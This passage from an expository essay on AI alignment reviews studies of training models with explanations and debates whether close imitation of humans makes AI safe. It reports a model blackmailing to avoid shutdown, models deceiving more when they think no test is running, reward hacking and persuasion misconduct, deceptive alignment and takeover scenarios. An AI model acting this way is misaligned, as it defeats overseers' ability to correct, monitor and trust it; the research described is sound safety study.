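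The cheese conversations are consistent with either value, just as a finished essay is consistent with more than one way of writing it. The documents determined which value the model learned from the conversations. This is strong evidence that explanations can change what a model learns from good answers, though a taste in cheese is much simpler than moral conduct.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that learn they may face replacement. They trained two Qwen models on documents explaining why an AI should not protect itself at any cost, followed by conversations showing good behavior. The rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training only on the conversations, with reasoning traces in the style of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. But the documents gave the first method an extra 41 million tokens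 of training data. With many more conversations, the second method matched the first in one of the two models.

A third experiment did hold the amount of data constant. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a policy with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned behavior. The explanations had a clearer advantage in keeping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

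Dubiński and colleagues compared training on the same answers with and without their reasoning, but used deliberately bad answers. They told a model to answer trivia questions wrongly as a game, and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 of these examples, with or without the reasoning. When they repeated the game instruction and asked unrelated questions, 3.1% of answers were misaligned after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. The model wrote no reasoning during this test, so extra thinking time can't explain the difference. The reasoning in the training examples had apparently changed what the model learned from the wrong answers, perhaps by showing that they were given as part of a game.

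However, most of the improvement remained after the researchers deleted the reasoning traces, so the reasoning text was not the largest influence. The baseline was an earlier run in which the teacher answered without reasoning first, and the misalignment rate was 18.4%. The researchers suggest that the empty markers left in the data may have had some effect. The teacher may also have written different answers after thinking.

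*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that good conduct can spread without teaching a model why it is good. The researchers, working at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, such as retracting a medical claim that nobody could verify, and the reward depended on the response meeting them.

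The new model did better than a model with the same amount of training on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, including tests of cheating on programming tasks. A third model, trained on the same varied conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests in that comparison, so the improvement required the reward for good conduct.

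Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare this model with one that had learned from explanations, so reasons might have helped even more. The model may also have developed reasons of its own while learning to earn the reward. The results still show that developers don't always need to supply reasons.

### Do the stated reasons guide conduct?

A model can also learn to discuss ethics without letting the discussion affect what it does, much as models can use a hint without mentioning it in their traces. In the blackmail test, a model that had not been trained on the advice data acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but did it anyway, because a shutdown would end its mission. A model trained on that data considered five options and accepted the shutdown. Both models reasoned about ethics, but they gave different weight to their goal.

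Training that rewards results can override correct reasoning. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to persuade and gave them detailed guidance on which strategies to avoid. The guidance initially reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% in one model and 13.8% in another. As training continued to reward successful persuasion, the models soon returned to those strategies, even though their traces indicated that they could identify the prohibited ones. Penalizing the strategies directly did reduce their use.

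Pathmanathan and Huang found that their students' unsafe answers also tended to contain reasoning. To trace these answers, they measured the KL divergence between each student and the same model before safety training. The divergence was smaller on unsafe answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the old behavior persisted despite the new style of reasoning. The students were also inconsistent. For many harmful requests that a student first answered unsafely, more than half of its eight sampled answers were safe.

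Training can improve a model's conduct in ways that don't depend on the particular reasons the model gives. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a Llama model to follow rules it had stated itself. The rules were vague, and the training mostly made the model better behaved in general. A predictor that never saw the rules correctly predicted the model's behavior 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0% before training, so much of the change had little to do with what any specific rule required.

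OpenAI tested the influence of stated reasoning more directly by editing its models' traces in the deception tests. The models deceived more often when OpenAI removed remarks that the situation might be a test, and less often when it added them. The trace did affect conduct in this case, but the reason that influenced the models was that someone might be checking. Training on the rules against deception had also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, so some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may not carry over to ordinary use.

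## Would a close imitator of people be safe?

If imitating people closely were enough to make a model safe, developers would have less need to teach it good conduct. A perfect imitator of a decent person would do only what that person might do. This reasoning is strongest when a system accurately copies people's outward actions in familiar situations. It is weaker when the copy is rough or runs much faster than a person, and it applies to only part of the training behind today's leading models.

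### Why extinction would be bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. Imitation training discourages such behavior, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts extinction must explain carefully how the training would fail.

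The point about control is weaker than the point about extinction. Nobody has been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do with that ability. Some would probably use it, but far fewer would want everyone dead, since even a tyrant has family, friends and admirers. The argument also doesn't rule out lesser harms, because a close imitator of a fraudster would commit fraud.

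The argument concerns actions, so it applies best to process imitation. Suppose a system learns only from finished essays and then gets a web browser and an email account. The essays don't show how their writers used either, so anything the system does with them would count as route error, which artifact imitation ignores, rather than as poor imitation of an essay. A model that can only print text has less of this freedom because producing text is its only action.

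In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give a formal guarantee for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they can put an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer.

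Cohen had sketched a similar scheme in an online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). The imitator asks for help whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount $\varepsilon$ from the answer. Let $p$ be the person's policy, $q$ the imitator's weighted average of all the policies it considers possible, and $w$ the weight it gives to the true one. The expected gain in information is the weighted average of every candidate's KL divergence from $q$. The true policy contributes $w\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ to this average, and no contribution is negative. Whenever the imitator acts without asking, therefore,

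$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ nats and $w = 0.2$, the divergence is at most 0.05 nats. In a strange situation the candidate policies disagree, so the imitator asks instead of guessing. But the person's policy has to be among the candidates, and Cohen accepts that calculating the expected gain exactly is impractical.

### A planner inside the imitator

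Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six arguments against their view. Several involve an optimizer inside the imitator, a part that searches for ways to reach its own goal.

The risk that is hardest to dismiss is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, training produces a network with one part that can predict what a person would do and another part that plans. The planner predicts that training will change it if the network's output differs from human behavior, so it lets the network imitate people perfectly and pursues its own goal only after developers deploy the system.

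Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would have no reason to hold such beliefs. Training favors a planner only if it helps to predict people, and it can do that without any idea of a world that continues after the prediction. They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. Its only job during training is to approve the imitation every time, which requires no intelligence, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful.

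The second reply is less secure. Training changes parameters only to the extent that they affect the loss, and a planner that always approves might affect it very little. Cohen and Hutter think the effect is very unlikely to be zero, but if it is small, training could take a long time to remove the planner. They admit that their reply depends on the network's design, and that it is harder to make if the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates. On the first reply, OpenAI found that some of its models do detect when they are being tested. Those models had also learned from rewards, so they don't show that imitation alone would produce a planner that can detect that it is in training.

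In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a predictor could be unsafe even without deception. Good prediction requires choosing what to compute, so a predictor may contain a part that makes those choices with the single goal of an accurate prediction. Taking control of the world's computers would serve that goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part should come to model its choices as affecting only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction is produced. They reason that a model in which those choices also affect the outside world would be more complex, and that the part has never observed such an effect.

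This reply is persuasive when training scores each prediction separately, much as MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. Controlling more computers would mostly improve later predictions, and training doesn't credit the current prediction for those improvements. The reply would be weaker for a system that kept learning while it acted, because it could learn how its own output changes what it has to predict next.

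Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish having the ability from using it. A planning routine might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. This argument works better for systems that only print text, and developers now connect models to email accounts and code editors, which carry out plans. Cohen and Hutter's other argument still applies, which is that a system predicting people only needs to simulate human planning, which is often a bit lazy, rather than planning that would use every available resource.

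Krueger objected in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" can be a simpler idea than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. But a predictor has to fit all its data, and no person in the data took over the world to make sure a task got done. This reply seems right for a well-trained imitator, but in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger worried about earlier stages of training. Neural networks often seem to learn through sudden insights, so one might learn to plan before it learns the limits on how people plan. Developers could reduce this danger by not letting the system act until it imitates well.

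Branwen imagined a text imitator that comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a good imitation of the author's story wouldn't contain a working plan either. Their argument addresses extinction but not smaller harms. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave dangerous medical advice, which requires no superhuman planning. Process imitation could help with such harms, because a recording of a novelist at work shows a person inventing a villain, while the published dialogue contains only what the villain says.

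Christiano makes a strange argument, though he thinks only that it might be correct. If a predictor considers every possible explanation of its data, one of them will be that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data. Once the predictor relied on this explanation, the beings could insert errors that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the explanation still has to specify our world and the place in it where the data come from, so adding the beings only makes it more complicated. Their reply seems sound, although nobody can calculate how complicated such explanations are.

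### When an exact copy is out of reach

All these replies assume that the system imitates people well. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He sees the appeal of an AI that never does anything its user wouldn't do, since such an AI would not plot to take over the world unless the user would. But machines and people have different abilities, so most real systems will have to approximate the user's behavior, and the result depends on how they do it.

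His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. To see what counts as the best imitation, compare three robots by how often they would do the same thing as the person on a given attempt:

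| How often the robot fails | Chance that robot and person do the same thing | Attempts that end in a finished stack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% |

The robot that always fails is the best imitator, and behavioral cloning would also select it, because failing is the only thing the person did that the robot can copy. The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the person never demonstrated.

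In artifact imitation, by contrast, the training data contain only the finished stacks and collapsed piles, and the robot in the middle row matches them perfectly. Copying the process makes the robot useless here because the process includes a speed it can't reach. But a robot that stacked the blocks by some dangerous method could match the artifacts just as well.

Cohen was less worried. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he argued that a good enough predictor will learn to do whatever a person does, within the limits of what it can learn. He saw Christiano's complaint as a wish for an AI that solves the task safely by any means, which everyone would prefer if they knew how to build it. This is a fair answer when the machine is capable of everything the person can do, but it doesn't help the robot, which can't learn to stack in 3 seconds however much data it gets.

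### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano's own remedy is to change the demonstrations. His *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, describes a game with three players. Hugh is a person who can do the task, Arthur is the AI that has to learn it, and Eva is another AI that tries to tell their work apart. In the version for a system already in use, Eva takes a point from Arthur if she guesses correctly and gives him one if she is wrong.

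So far, this resembles GAIL, which also trains a policy to fool a classifier. Christiano also has Hugh try to look like Arthur. Hugh must always complete the task, but he does it in whatever way Eva is most likely to mistake for the AI's. In the block example, Hugh would stack the blocks slowly, so that Arthur could succeed and still pass for Hugh.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, applies the idea to a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva discovers that anyone who collects a star must be human. Arthur may then waste effort trying to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. Under Christiano's scheme, the human learns that collecting stars identifies him, so he stops and aims for a high score without them. Eva then looks for another difference, and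 the process repeats.

The method can teach Arthur a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk, Arthur can only crawl, and Eva watches them move, it can't teach Arthur to move at all. But if the task is to deliver a parcel and she sees only the parcel at the door, both can succeed. Showing her only the product lets the AI learn more tasks, but it also prevents her from noticing a harmful way of doing them.

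Christiano argues that this arrangement would be safe because only Hugh aims at results in the world, while Arthur aims only to fool Eva. If Eva can recognize a catastrophe, she will know that Hugh would not have caused it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid one. Cohen first objected that Arthur would have a reason to take over the world and switch Eva off. He then withdrew most of the objection, because in existing systems of this type the AI learns about its judge only through changes to its own parameters. A more capable Arthur might understand more. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva decides, which could be difficult for any complicated task, and Christiano expects that Hugh would often need help from other AI systems.

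### How much thinking reaches the page?

Demonstrations don't show everything a person does. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts" and that the rest of human thinking is hidden and can't be put in a dataset. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system becomes powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". In that case, it would no longer be thinking as people do.

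Christiano replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He found the claim fairly plausible but not at all obvious. Because of five years of progress in language models, he thought there was a roughly 50% chance that imitating human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transforms the economy. He also noted that many methods fall between copying individual steps of reasoning and training a whole system on its results. He added that even if language is a shallow trace of thought, AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, because each prediction gets quick feedback.

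The two agree on more than this suggests. Christiano accepts that an AI trained on records of someone trying to be nice would be more likely to learn the process that produced the records than a general habit of niceness. He also accepts that AIs with very different motives could all do well in training once they pass some level of ability.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, raised in the discussion of this reply, is that imitation can produce powerful systems but not safe ones, because enough training would produce an optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that a model may plan because it imitates people, who plan, or it may imitate people because of what an optimizer inside it does. The second case is more worrying because the optimizer's goal might match human behavior only during training. Christiano expected most systems to be messier than either extreme.

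Language models at the time seemed to Christiano to be of the first kind. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a text they could predict only by solving it. The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues fits this observation, since their small model didn't learn to factor numbers even though its training rewarded that. He counted each stronger model of the first kind as weak evidence that any change to the second would come later, though neither side could say how much later.

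Richer process records would weaken Yudkowsky's argument without removing it. A record that shows more of a person's steps leaves less for the model to infer, as the partial results did in the parity experiments. But even think-aloud recordings omit whatever the person couldn't put into words, and finished texts omit far more.

Evidence from today's models can't settle the dispute. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by lc, a user of the forum LessWrong, leaves readers to judge the claim by current models. A commenter objected that those models no longer learn only by imitating people, and the essay itself describes companies spending billions of dollars on reinforcement learning tasks. The models that learned to reason from a thousand traces don't provide a test either, because other AI models wrote the traces.

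### People at unusual speed and scale

A perfect imitation of a person is only as safe as the person would be in the same circumstances, which could be very strange. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording a household of people at a computer, treating what they see as the situation and what they type as the action. Developers would then run many fast copies of the imitation to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The copies would write code, manage other copies and hack computers. A thousand copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of one person's work every day.

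In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai points out that machine learning systems tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. He was writing about real people with AI help, but a fast copy of a person would face the same problem.

Dai questioned Cohen about his proposal, asking whether a copy with no childhood in its training data would invent memories, and what it would do if it found out they were false. Dai also asked whether a copy that manages other copies might decide to take over the world. Cohen thought that copies of well-adjusted people would be unlikely to kill everyone, however strange their situation became. He tested this by asking what the real people would do if someone called them in to choose the next action.

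But the real people can't keep up with everything a fast copy sees. Cohen had suggested that copies could learn new skills from a textbook. He withdrew the suggestion when Dai asked about it, and conceded that the people might have time to review only the last hundred or so actions and observations. A longer process record would not solve the problem, because no one has recorded a person living at 100 times normal speed. Finished work provides even less guidance, since it rarely shows how its author handled pressure or temptation.

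Dai also doubted that a close imitator could arrive in time, because it would have to reproduce many details that matter neither to the task nor to safety, such as the way a particular image brings back a memory. An AI with a goal would need to model people only as well as the goal required. Cohen replied that the imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will meet, whereas the goal-directed AI must also predict how they would react to plans it never carries out. Both relied on intuition and offered no measurements. Christiano, too, thinks the main problem with imitation is that reaching a goal directly is often easier.

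### Many careful steps

An AI trained by imitation could exceed human ability. Christiano proposes training an AI to imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. With the new AI's help, the person can then produce better demonstrations for training the next one. After many rounds, a single answer could depend on a huge number of imitated steps.

Small errors could build up over such a chain, as they do in behavioral cloning. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* raises a problem that would remain even if every step were imitated perfectly. Suppose good people operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols according to rules. If none of them knows what the whole computation is for, their goodness has no effect on what it does. Letting them break the rules when they think it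 right wouldn't help, because none of them can tell when breaking the rules would be right.

In his response, Christiano called Yudkowsky's criticisms "legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with his account of them. The example shows that a system made of good parts can still be dangerous, but it doesn't show that every such system is. The risk should be smaller if each imitated person sees the purpose of the work and can refuse to continue. This limits how finely developers can divide a process. Short steps are easier to check one at a time, which is why MONA favors them, but they can make it harder to see what all the steps are for. Copying only the finished answers along the chain wouldn't help, because they would contain even less information about why anyone had asked the question.

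### Imitators that also learn from rewards

Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Training makes such agents as competent as possible rather than as human as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think that sufficiently capable ones could make extinction likely. They want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

The strongest language models first learn to predict text and then learn from rewards. During the second stage, developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the predictor, as measured by the KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading models of the time this way. It shows that the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, which weighs many possible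 explanations of what the person does.

The penalty can fail when the predictor is uncertain. Suppose a trusted person would never use a certain trick to earn a reward, but the predictor gives the trick a 1% chance. An agent that always uses the trick has a divergence from the predictor of $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6 nats, which a large enough reward could outweigh. Its divergence from the person would be infinite. Because the penalty only keeps the agent close to the predictor, it can allow actions that the person would never take.

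As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues suggest basing the limit on an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, as in the work with Nanda. The limit would then avoid allowing a reward-seeking agent's action just because the imitator was unsure whether a person would take it. So far, this approach takes too much computation to use without approximations.

Finished text contains relatively few records of people using a terminal or deciding whether to get around a restriction, so a predictor trained mostly on such text would be uncertain about how people act in those situations. Better process records could reduce the uncertainty that an agent might exploit, provided they include people choosing not to take a shortcut as well as people taking one.
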